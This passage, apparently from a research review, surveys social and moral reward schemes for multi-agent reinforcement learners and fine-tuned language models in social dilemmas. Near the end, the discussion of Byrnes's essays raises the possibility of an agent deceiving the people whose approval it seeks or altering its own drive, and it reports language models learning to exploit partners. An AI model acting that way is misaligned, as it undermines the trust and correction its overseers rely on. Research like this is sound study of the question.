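Judging by the reward formula, a target of 75° might be enough by itself. In Cleanup, w was 0.1. If everyone earns 65 points in 1,000 steps, an agent with a 90° target gets 0.065 points per step from apples and loses 0.079 for being 45° off target. It would do better to clean all the time, which brings no apples and no penalty. An agent with a 75° target loses only 0.052, so it comes out slightly ahead, whereas it would lose 0.026 by cleaning all the time, which is 15° off its target. The 90° target therefore encourages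 agents to specialise and the 75° target encourages them to share the work, even if they all have the same target. Training uniform populations at 75° would show whether this is right.

The angle itself affects behaviour. In each game, McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population with an average target angle of 75°. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. The program had assigned the targets at random, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain these results.

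McKee and colleagues also describe the policies learned in varied populations as more general. Each agent's group changed, but its partners always came from the population it had trained with, so the experiment did not test transfer to unfamiliar partners.

### Unfamiliar partners

A follow-up did test this. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a simpler reward without a penalty for missing a target:

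u = r cos θ + r̄ sin θ.

Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents together in three two-player games, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. Here an agent at 0° is selfish, one at 45° weights its own reward and others' equally, and one at a negative angle is competitive. Players collect green tokens, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When two players meet, the mix of tokens each carries determines their payoffs in a Stag Hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, a game in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other and mutual defection is the worst outcome. A fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players who can eat mushrooms that reward themselves or the others. As intended, agents with higher angles collected more green tokens and ate more of the mushrooms that benefit others.

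Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent against them. They tested the new agent with partners it had never met, including steady cooperators, steady defectors and players that return whatever they receive. In the table, an agent that did best in every test would score 1, and one that did worst in every test would score 0.

| Game | Trained against varied angles | Trained against selfish agents | Selfish agents trained together |
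|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with varied partners gave the best of these three scores only in the Stag Hunt, where the margin was just 0.02 with three runs per condition. The agents' behaviour changed more than their scores. In the Stag Hunt, the agent trained with varied partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while the one trained with selfish partners always defected. In Externality Mushrooms, variety in skill helped more than variety in motives. Including earlier, less capable versions of the same agents among the training partners raised the score from 0.619 to 0.764 with varied angles and from 0.612 to 0.846 with selfish partners.

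In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new agent learned to defect against everyone. With the payoffs used here, cooperation becomes the better choice at a prosocial weight of 0.4, or an angle of about 34°. Agents at 60° and 75°, well above this threshold, cooperate whatever their partner does, while agents at −15° and 0° always defect. None of the four responds to its partner's choices, so a selfish agent has no reason to cooperate with any of them.

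### Moral rewards when agents choose their partners

Agents that can choose their partners might avoid exploiters. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied this with 16 agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. In every episode, each agent sees what all the others did last, picks one of them and plays one round with it. Most of the agents learn from a moral reward that replaces the game's payoffs:

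- A utilitarian agent gets the sum of both players' payoffs.
- A norm-following agent loses 5 points if it defects against a partner that cooperated last time. Otherwise it gets nothing.
- An equality agent gets more reward the closer the two payoffs are.
- A kind agent gets 5 points whenever it cooperates.

Four more types have the opposite rewards. For example, the aggressive agent gets 5 points whenever it defects, and the anti-utilitarian agent gains when the total payoff is low. The ninth type is selfish and learns from the game's payoffs. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types. Tennant and colleagues trained every population 20 times, for 30,000 episodes each time.

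Cooperation reached about 70% when most agents were utilitarian or kind. In the majority-kind population, it rose early, fell to about 60% around episode 9,000, and became steady only after episode 13,000.

When most agents followed the norm, cooperation stayed at about 60%, although the norm-followers cooperated almost all the time. They had learned to choose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which then exploited them. A norm-follower loses moral reward only by defecting against a cooperator. With a partner that always defects, both actions earn it zero, so it has no incentive to defect. Norm-followers got the lowest game payoffs of any type, but the moral reward they learned from was often high.

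Partner choice therefore did not protect the cooperators. In the norm-following population, norm-following agents made up half of the agents but received fewer than half of the choices, even from one another. Selfish agents defected most of the time but did not become unpopular. Both selfish agents and agents rewarded for betraying cooperators often chose norm-following and kind partners, which are easy to exploit.

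Selfish agents mostly defected in all nine populations. They cooperated most, at close to 40%, when the majority were equality agents. Equality agents get their full reward whenever both players make the same move, even if both defect, so they did not cooperate reliably themselves. An equality agent should copy its partner's last move if it expects the partner to repeat it, which gives a selfish partner something to gain from cooperating. Tennant and colleagues did not isolate this mechanism, but it would explain why equality agents influenced selfish agents more than kind agents did.

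### Who is connected to whom

A social reward can also apply to only some agents. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, placed agents in a network and added the rewards of selected neighbours to each agent's own. Depending on the condition, these were all of the agent's neighbours, only those with which it formed a triangle, or only those on the shortest path to the best-connected position in the network. They trained groups of 5, 7, 9 and 20 agents in Cleanup and Harvest, with five runs per condition. Without a network, the average agent earned 3 points in Cleanup and 48 in Harvest.

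The simplest network is a star, in which four outer agents are each linked only to a hub. Under the first rule, the hub's reward is its own plus those of the four outer agents, so four fifths of the weight is on others' rewards, compared with one half for an outer agent. In Cleanup, the hub did nothing but clean in all five runs. In every network examined, at least one of the agents with the most neighbours became the main cleaner and got the least reward.

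Under the triangle rule, a cooperative clique can train alongside selfish agents. In a five-agent network shaped like a house, the three agents in the roof cared about one another, while the other two belonged to no triangle and were selfish learners. The clique's members divided cleaning and harvesting among themselves. The two outsiders did no cleaning but ate the apples that the clique's cleaning made possible. Under the third rule, the best-connected agent was the one that ate without cleaning, because the others cared about it.

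In Harvest, some clique members fired their beams about three times as often as their allies did. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as punishment that protects the clique's apples. This is plausible given the rewards, since a clique member loses 1 point for hitting an outsider but 51 for hitting an ally, whose fine counts as its own loss. In the star network, the hub shares the losses of every agent it can hit. It learned to punish overharvesting in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at each other and the group had the lowest collective return of any network.

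The links in these experiments stayed fixed during each run. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) let agents change them. When a learning agent faced a partner that always cooperated, cooperation collapsed if the links were fixed or only partly changeable, because the learner exploited its partner. When agents could change links freely, cooperation dipped after about 100,000 episodes and then recovered. If the partner copied the learner's last move, most runs ended in mutual cooperation whether or not the links could change.

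### Selfish learners among cooperators

A selfish learner thus tends to exploit partners that cooperate unconditionally and to cooperate with partners that respond to what it does. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) found the same contrast in Coins, the game in which an agent loses points when the other agent takes its coins. A selfish learner paired with a trained, purely cooperative agent learned to take all the coins. When the partner switched between cooperating and defecting in response to the learner's behaviour, the learner came to cooperate, and both agents earned more in the long run.

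A designer can build such responses into an intrinsic reward. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained a selfish agent together with "imitators", which lose reward in proportion to

(Nᵢₘ − Nₛ)²,

where Nᵢₘ is a fading sum of how much the imitator's recent actions have helped or harmed others, and Nₛ is the same sum for the selfish agent. In one version, the researchers specified what counts as helpful. In the other, the imitator trained a network to estimate how the selfish agent's actions changed its own future return, and then applied the network to both agents' behaviour. This second version needs players with the same actions and payoffs, so it doesn't suit groups with unequal roles.

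The imitators start cleaning when the selfish agent does, which makes apples grow for everyone, and stop when it stops. This makes free-riding less attractive even to an agent that doesn't care about the others. Groups of five reached better outcomes in both Cleanup and Harvest with imitators present. In Coins, the imitators improved on selfish learners but fell short of the near-perfect cooperation that an earlier method achieved with ready-made cooperating and defecting policies.

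The selfish agents in these groups learned alongside the imitators from the start, so they were not newcomers to a settled group. The same is true of the clique's outsiders in the network experiments. The selfish agent that Madhushani and colleagues added to a trained population is closer to a newcomer, but its partners were frozen, so they couldn't learn to respond to it. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* reports that its reciprocating agents resisted exploitation even by agents that take their partners' learning into account, but again all the agents were learning at the same time. Whether selfish agents would multiply depends on selection. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) found that selection can favour learners with social preferences in most classical two-player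 repeated games.

### Rewards that grow or shrink

Changed rewards can upset cooperation even if the dilemma stays the same. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, consider changes of the form

r′ = cr + b,

where c is positive and all agents get the same c and b. Such a change keeps the order of the payoffs, so a Prisoner's Dilemma remains one. But it can defeat an incentive of fixed size. In their example, mutual cooperation pays −1, mutual defection −2, exploiting 0 and being exploited −3. One existing method, MATE, has agents exchange a fixed token worth 1 point, which is just enough to make cooperation the better choice. If all payoffs double, the token has to be worth 2.

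Their own method, DRIVE, derives the incentive from the current rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that reward. DRIVE adds the lowest reply to the reporting agent's reward and subtracts the same kind of difference from the reward of the agent that replied. In the example, an exploiter reports 0 and its victim replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The exploiter then learns from −3 and the victim from 0, so their payoffs are swapped. Cooperating is now better whether the partner cooperates (−1 against −3) or defects (0 against −2), and this remains true if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten.

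Altmann and colleagues tested the methods in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve, running each condition 20 times. Rewards followed one of four schedules over 4,000 rounds of training: they grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, started at ten times the original and rose in steps, or swung up and down while fading. DRIVE's learning curves hardly changed under the first three schedules. Under the swinging schedule, cooperation dipped when rewards came close to zero and then recovered. MATE, which had matched DRIVE when rewards were constant, got worse in every case except steadily growing rewards in Harvest, and sometimes did worse than plain learners. The learned incentives of Yang and colleagues held up only in four-agent Coins.

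Inequity aversion also did badly, never beating plain learners in Coins, but the changing rewards probably didn't cause this. Its penalties are multiples of the differences between rewards, so doubling all rewards doubles the penalties, and raising all rewards by the same amount leaves the penalties unchanged. In a simple payoff table, inequity aversion should therefore tolerate these changes as well as DRIVE does, and so should a prosocial weight. Its settings are a more likely cause. Altmann and colleagues used β = 0.05, the value that had worked with reward traces in Cleanup. With that value, exploiting a cooperator in their Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 0 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.15, still far better than the −1 for mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium only if β were at least one third, whatever the scale of the rewards.

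Several other social rewards would need new settings if the value of an apple changed. The penalty for missing a target angle depends only on the ratio between rewards, so if apples became worth ten times as much, the penalty would stay the same size and matter a tenth as much. An influence reward and a penalty for cleaning less than the group have the same weakness, because neither depends on what an apple is worth.

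DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. A defector that doesn't report its reward, such as a selfish newcomer that ignores the exchange, keeps the full gain from exploiting its partner. A neighbour that replies falsely can cause an undeserved penalty. The tests changed only the size of the rewards. A change in how fast apples regrow could alter the dilemma, and the proofs do not cover that.

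### Switching the extra rewards off

The most drastic change is to remove the added reward. This does not affect a frozen policy, which no longer uses rewards, but agents that continue to learn then do so only from the original game's rewards.

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) tested this with incentives from outside the agents. A planning program learned to give two learners extra rewards and penalties until they cooperated with high probability. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planner off and let the learners continue for another 4,000. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, one or both learners went back to defecting. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which describes the same experiment, contrasts this with the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is a stable equilibrium without added incentives.

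Once the learners cooperated, the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation, because threatening to punish defection required smaller changes to their rewards. Cooperation can therefore depend on an incentive that changes the learners' rewards very little. The small reputation penalty in trained Cleanup agents might work the same way.

None of these studies removed the social reward from agents that had learned with it and then let the whole group go on learning. Among those that used an intrinsic reward, Eccles and colleagues came closest. They removed the imitators, which had the social reward, and continued training the selfish agents, which returned to free-riding. Judging by the Schelling diagrams of Guo and colleagues, cooperation would be more likely to survive the removal of the reward in open-field Harvest than in Cleanup.

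## Social rewards found by selection or fitted to people

In most experiments so far, researchers set the weights of the social reward by hand, usually by trying several values and keeping the best. The right values differed between games and sometimes stopped working when the rewards changed. A designer can instead run a search that keeps the rewards whose agents do well, or estimate a reward from how people behave.

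### When the best reward is not the goal itself

One might expect an agent to do best if its reward is exactly what the designer wants it to achieve. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can be wrong. Building on Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), they separate the reward an agent learns from and its fitness, a score for its whole life. For a given kind of learner and a given range of environments, the best reward function is

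r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)],

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the best reward can never do worse than fitness, and it may do better.

In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the others. Fitness was the number of worms eaten. The bird could see a worm only when standing on the same square, but it planned its moves with a model based on the false assumption that the bird could see everything that mattered.

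| What the bird's reward depends on | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a bonus for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird usually got stuck because its model predicted worms in places where it had found them before. The best reward weighted the bonus at 0.989 and eating at 0.147, and it made the bird search the corridors systematically. In a second experiment, food appeared only in the second half of an agent's life. The best reward also favoured opening empty boxes, so the agent had already learned to reach and open them by the time food appeared.

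Singh and colleagues conclude that such added rewards make up for an agent's limits, such as a short life or a poor model of the world. Potential-based shaping could not have helped the bird, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and the bird would still have chosen badly using its faulty model. A social reward might similarly help limited learners by giving them an early warning of harm. But these experiments involved single agents, and in a group the designer also has to decide whose fitness counts.

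### Selecting a reward in Cleanup and Harvest

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, ran a search of this kind in Cleanup and Harvest. They kept a population of 50 agents and drew five of them for each episode, with 500 episodes running in parallel. A small neural network, the reward network, calculated each agent's intrinsic reward, so that agent i learned from

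uᵢ = rᵢ + vᵀσ(Wᵀfᵢ + b).

The list fᵢ contains the reward traces of all five players, starting with the agent's own. The network forms two weighted sums of these traces, adds a constant to each, and replaces negative results with zero (the function σ). It then combines the two results using the output weights v₁ and v₂. The network has only 14 adjustable numbers, and their values determine whether an agent gains or loses reward when others eat apples.

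Learning and selection worked at different speeds. Each agent improved its policy by reinforcement learning while its reward network stayed the same. Over millions of steps, the program compared average extrinsic returns, replaced the less successful networks with copies of the more successful ones, and made small random changes. Agents also inherited policies that earlier agents had learned, which animals cannot do.

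Wang and colleagues varied who owned the reward networks and how the program chose partners. Under matching, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking used the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it used how far an agent's return fell below the group's average, so an agent that played poorly could also count as cooperative.

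| Reward network | Partners | Return in Cleanup | Return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Matched | No better | No better |
| Own network, selected on own return | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Own network, selected on own return | Matched | Very high | Very high |
| One network for all five players, selected on group return | Random | Very high | Very high |

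The groups with a shared network did about as well as the matched groups, and as well as the earlier inequity-averse agents, whose weights Hughes and colleagues had set by hand.

### Why the structure of the population mattered

The five-player public goods game, in which each contributed dollar pays $0.75 to every player, shows why selection failed with random partners. Suppose some reward networks make an agent contribute its dollar and others make it keep the dollar. Contributors and free-riders meet the same partners on average, but a contributor ends up with $0.25 less than a free-rider. Selection therefore removes the networks that lead to contributing, although five contributors would earn $3.75 each and five free-riders only $1.

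If contributors play only with contributors, they get the 3.75 and selection favours them. A shared network has the same effect, because all five players then have the same motive. The group's return is then five times the average return of the agents using the network, so selecting on either gives the same ranking. Sharing matters because a network that produces free-riders can no longer benefit from agents whose network produces cleaners.

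Matching did not help agents without reward networks. They still learned only from the reward for their own apples, so there were probably few cooperators to match with each other.

In Wang and colleagues' work, selection determined how much each agent cared about the others, but the researchers chose the conditions for that selection, including who played with whom, which agents shared a network and whose return counted as fitness. With random partners and individual fitness, the same search found nothing useful in Cleanup. Biologists also explain altruism partly by population structure, such as a tendency of cooperators to meet one another, but nobody arranges that structure in nature to produce altruism.

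Wang and colleagues did not train agents directly on the group's total return, so it is unclear how much the search improves on that much simpler method. They also did not add an agent with a different reward network to a group that shared one. In the public goods game, such an agent would again gain 0.25 by free-riding, so a motive that spread in groups with a shared network might not last in mixed groups.

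### Different motives for different games

The selected networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights was close to zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple motive in which other agents' rewards are rewarding in themselves. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs, which they interpret as a more complex motive that also keeps others from eating too many apples.

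The weights on the individual traces were mostly positive in both games. A single sum with only positive weights cannot measure whether an agent is earning more or less than the others, so the motive selected in Cleanup looks more like a share in everyone's rewards than like inequity aversion. Hand-set inequity aversion produced a similar return, so a high return does not show that a game requires the motive the search found.

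In Harvest, two sums with opposite signs could reward eating up to a certain rate and penalise it above that rate. This reading is tentative because Wang and colleagues inferred the motives from the weights and did not test them separately.

Another version replaced the traces with each agent's own prediction of its future reward. Agents with shared networks based on these predictions still did better than agents without a reward network, but they were less stable and usually did worse than agents with networks based on traces. The predictions are poor early in training, when the agents most need guidance. In Harvest, using predictions also led to more fining and less equal returns.

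Equality was generally lower in Cleanup than in Harvest, even when the group's return was high. A group's return is the same whoever eats the apples, so selecting for a high return does not favour dividing them evenly.

### Learning a reward from ranked outcomes

Selection needs a long series of trials in which agents learn under each new reward. A quicker method is to score finished episodes and work out which reward would have favoured the better ones. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) applies this method to a small Harvest-like game with two agents and one tree of 16 apples.

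They first recorded 500 episodes in which the agents moved at random and some apples disappeared halfway through. They scored each episode for resilience, meaning how well the group withstood the loss and recovered from it. The score is the harmonic mean of four measures, which cover the agents' consumption, the apples remaining, inequality, and the time agents waited between meals. A harmonic mean gives more weight to low values. If three measures are 1 and the fourth is 0.25, the score is 0.57, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.81.

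The program then adjusted a reward function R until episodes with higher scores also earned more total reward. For every pair in which episode τ₁ ranked above τ₂, it reduced the error

max(0, δ − (R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))),

which is zero once the better episode leads by at least the margin δ. The best version calculated R from six features, such as how many apples remained and how far each agent was from the nearest one. Agents learned from R plus a reward for the apples they ate themselves.

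Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested the trained agents in longer episodes with three disruptions: apples disappeared, regrowth slowed, and one agent moved at random for a while. The agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 episodes, much less often than agents rewarded only for their own apples, and they ate more in total. In a larger game with four agents and three trees, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents rewarded only for apples.

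The agents never saw the resilience score, but it determined what they learned to value. Some of the learned rewards scored well because they preserved the apples by making agents eat very little, so Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared 27 versions and chose one that also did well on consumption and other measures. They had designed its six features by hand, and versions that learned from the raw state of the game did worse. Here too, people did much of the design, and each episode was scored with a formula rather than by a person.

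### Inferring how much an agent cares

A designer who wants agents to serve people needs to know what those people want and how much they care about one another. Behaviour alone often leaves this unclear. Suppose a cook keeps bringing ingredients to the pot. The cook may enjoy cooking, or may be helping a colleague who does. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how to tell these apart. They assume that agent i acts on

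Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ/(n − 1)) Σⱼ rⱼ,

where rᵢ is its private reward, the sum runs over the other members of a group of n, and λᵢ is its level of altruism. A selfish agent has λ = 0, and a negative value means that it gains when others lose. In a pair, λ = 1 corresponds to a prosocial weight of 0.5.

An observer can solve this by watching each agent in more than one group. If the cook stops bringing ingredients when the new partner gains nothing from cooking, the cook was probably helping the earlier partner. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, under their assumptions, observing each agent in two groups is enough to determine every altruism level exactly and every private reward up to a constant, if the partners behave differently enough. One extra agent makes this possible, because n + 1 agents can form enough different groups of n.

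Their practical method first estimates the agents' policies from recorded behaviour, then looks for rewards under which those policies would be nearly optimal. They tested it in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, working two at a time. After inferring the chefs' rewards, they replaced one chef with an artificial partner and varied its altruism. The last column of the table shows how far the remaining chef's results were from its results with a partner that knew the true rewards.

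| Method | Error in altruism | Error in private rewards | Error in the chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, three pairs observed | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| New method, one pair observed | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Earlier method (MAMQL), one pair observed | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With the earlier method, raising the partner's altruism did not help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was giving more weight to a wrong estimate of the chef's reward. A large prosocial weight is therefore harmful if the estimate of the other agent's reward is bad enough.

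All the chefs were simulated and fitted the model's assumptions. Each was equally altruistic towards everyone and knew the others' private rewards. People often treat friends and rivals differently and may misjudge what others want, so the method still needs to be tested on human behaviour.

### A guilt penalty fitted to people's happiness

*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) used data from an earlier brain-imaging experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Sometimes only their own money was at stake, sometimes a partner's was too, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, the participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

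Mehta and Shah defined guilt as the extra drop in happiness when a partner lost out because of the participant's choice and not the partner's own. They estimated this difference at 1.118 and used it as the weight w in a reward for pairs of learning agents. Apart from a scaling constant, an agent that chose the lottery received

its own payoff − w × max(0, expected payoff − partner's payoff).

The agents then trained in a similar lottery game with one of four weights.

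| Weight on guilt | How the researchers chose it | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Selfish baseline | 10% |
| 0.5 | By hand | 15% |
| 1 | By hand | 40% |
| 1.118 | From people's happiness ratings | 46% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | – | 48% |

The fitted weight came closest to the human rate, but this is weak evidence that the method works. The estimate had a standard error of 7.39, which gives a 95% interval of about −13 to 16, too wide to show whether guilt made people less happy. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and treat the weight as a starting assumption. They describe it as neurally grounded, but calculated it from choices and ratings without using the brain scans.

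The units also differ, since the estimate is in points of happiness per bad outcome and w multiplies a shortfall in money. Nothing in the data implies that the two numbers should be equal, so the close match may be a coincidence. Each condition also had only one training run, which makes the small difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 hard to interpret. People may have chosen the safe payment partly because they disliked risk to themselves, whereas the selfish agents had no such dislike.

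Matching human behaviour is also a different aim from earning a high return. The selfish agents had the highest total return, 22.7 compared with 18.4 for agents with the fitted weight, although these totals may include the guilt penalties. Before fitting a reward to people, a designer has to decide whether human behaviour is the right target.

### The argument over copying human drives

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes a general case for learning from human motives. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but neglected training signals, and that evolution probably built many specialised ones into the brain.

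Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has tried to identify the social rewards in the human brain. *Social drives 1* (2025) treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with an innate reward function and describes a "sympathy reward", which makes people feel good when their friends, or people they admire, seem happy, and bad when those people seem to suffer. *Social drives 2* (2025) adds an "approval reward", which makes it pleasant to be liked or admired by such people, or just to imagine it. Byrnes attributes both rewards to one circuit deep in the brain, but the circuit is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet identified all its parts.

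Byrnes describes these drives as having both good and bad effects. Sympathy depends on whether someone counts as a friend, and an enemy's suffering can feel pleasant. A person can relieve the discomfort of sympathy by helping, but also by looking away, treating the sufferer as less than human, or deciding the sufferer is fine. Others can exploit sympathy by displaying emotions. The desire for approval leads people to help others and follow norms, but also to seek status, claim credit, avoid blame and flatter. It also draws people toward whatever their friends admire, whether honesty or ruthlessness.

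A designer can leave out some of these faults. An inequity-averse agent, for example, cannot escape its penalty by looking elsewhere, and its reward formula treats all other agents alike. Wang and colleagues note that their reward networks face little selection pressure to treat co-players differently when partners are random. A social reward therefore need not be partial, although partiality might return if selection took place among rival groups.

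Byrnes wants machines to have something like approval reward because it makes people follow norms when nobody is watching. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes argues that institutions work because almost everyone takes pride in following norms and will punish those who break them. Agents that followed norms only when it benefited them would keep looking for exceptions. Byrnes expects future reinforcement learners to lack this motive unless programmers write it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do.

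Byrnes thinks rewarding good behaviour is not enough, because a robot rewarded whenever someone notices it following a rule learns to want to be noticed. The reputation penalty in Cleanup responds only to actions, but human approval reward also responds to thoughts, so a person can feel ashamed of a plan before carrying it out.

One reader of *Social drives 2* doubted that approval could explain why people began to punish norm-breakers. If nobody yet punishes dishonesty, punishing a liar does not show others that one values honesty, so it earns no approval. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, such as being obstructed, and observers learn to treat anger as a sign of what someone values. People can then win approval by getting angry in defense of norms their friends admire. Learning agents with public labels had similar difficulty getting started.

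Readers of *6 reasons* also raised the possibility that an agent might cheat its own drive, either by deceiving the people whose approval it wants or by altering the part of itself that imagines their reactions. One reader reported having done something similar by replacing the imagined audience with a fictional character, and then feeling proud of selfish acts. Byrnes also worries that approval reward might fail in an artificial agent, but leaves the question open. An artificial agent would not grow up in a human body or a human society. This is a reason for caution because, in the framework of Singh and colleagues, the best reward depends on both the learner and its environment.

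Another reader questioned using humans as a model at all, arguing that evolution left people with serious failings and that engineers could build systems with stricter safety properties. Byrnes answered that safety also depends on where a system's abilities come from. In Go, Byrnes said, every known way to surpass human players produces a program that pursues only winning. Language models get many of their abilities by imitating people, and they already behave in some ways as if they wanted approval. Byrnes takes no position on whether this behaviour would last in more powerful models.

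## Language models fine-tuned with social rewards

Most of the agents described so far started from random behaviour, but a language model has already learned to continue human writing, which is full of people sharing, bargaining and cheating. A social reward therefore modifies its existing habits. To fine-tune the model by reinforcement learning, researchers describe a situation in words, let the model answer with an action, and adjust the network so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so that it still writes coherent text.

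### Habits before training

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that language models were biased towards cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, tend to free-ride in public goods games, according to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025).

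Language models can stop cooperating when they are trained on their own payoffs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families in three two-player dilemmas. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's payoff started above the level for greedy play and gradually fell to it. In a bargaining game, the models learned to tell their partner honestly how much they valued the coins and then claim them all.

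A model may also habitually choose an action only because of the word used to label it. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters controlled seven agents in Cleanup. It chose the action labelled as cleaning 95.8% of the time but never turned to face the waste, so the group got no apples. Reinforcement learning on the same prompt raised this rate to 98.4%, because training can only strengthen actions that the model tries.

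### Moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, with the moral rewards from their work on simple learners. They wanted to specify values explicitly, as an alternative to training on human ratings, which leaves values implicit in people's preferences between answers.

The prompt showed the payoff table and both players' last moves. It used the labels "action1" for cooperation and "action2" for defection, and did not include the game's name. The table below gives the model's reward when its partner cooperated in the previous round.

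| This round | Selfish | Norm | Joint welfare | Selfish plus norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Model cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Model defects, partner cooperates | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

Under the same norm as in the earlier work, the model is penalized only for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time. The penalty here is 3 points. Under every scheme, an answer other than the two permitted actions earns −6.

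Under the joint-welfare reward, cooperating always adds 2 points, so the model should cooperate unconditionally. Under the combined reward, it scores higher by cooperating after the partner has cooperated and defecting after the partner has defected.

In the main experiments, the model played against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, which repeats the model's last move, or a copy of itself that was also learning. Further runs used partners that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, with five runs per condition.

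Against tit-for-tat, the selfish model learned to defect almost every time. Steady cooperation would have earned it 3 points per round instead of 1, but each answer probably received credit only for its own round. The model with the norm reward almost never betrayed a cooperator, and the one with the joint-welfare reward learned mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time across runs and also avoided betraying cooperators. Results were similar when two models learned together, with slightly more defection under the joint-welfare and combined rewards.

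Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could replace a selfish strategy. They trained models on the game's payoffs for 500 episodes, then on the norm or joint-welfare reward for another 500. Cooperation rose, but not as high as in models trained on the moral reward throughout. In later tests, the two groups behaved similarly. The researchers did not test the opposite switch, so the study does not show whether moral behaviour survives later training on selfish rewards, though the results of Piche and colleagues suggest that it might not.

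### What carried over to other games

The trained models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other games with a partner that moved at random. Cooperation was relabeled "action3" and defection "action4". Models trained on the norm almost always followed it in all five games. But in the four new games, "cooperation" is only the researchers' name for one of the actions. A model can follow the norm by choosing action3 whenever its partner has just chosen action3, regardless of how either action affects the players.

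The joint-welfare reward is a better test because the action that helps most depends on the payoffs. In one game, two players who choose "defect" get 4 each, two who choose "cooperate" get 1 each, and players who choose differently get nothing. If the partner chooses at random, defecting gives the pair 4 points on average and cooperating gives it 1. The model trained on joint welfare still cooperated almost every time. It had learned which action raised welfare in the training game but did not adapt to the new payoffs.

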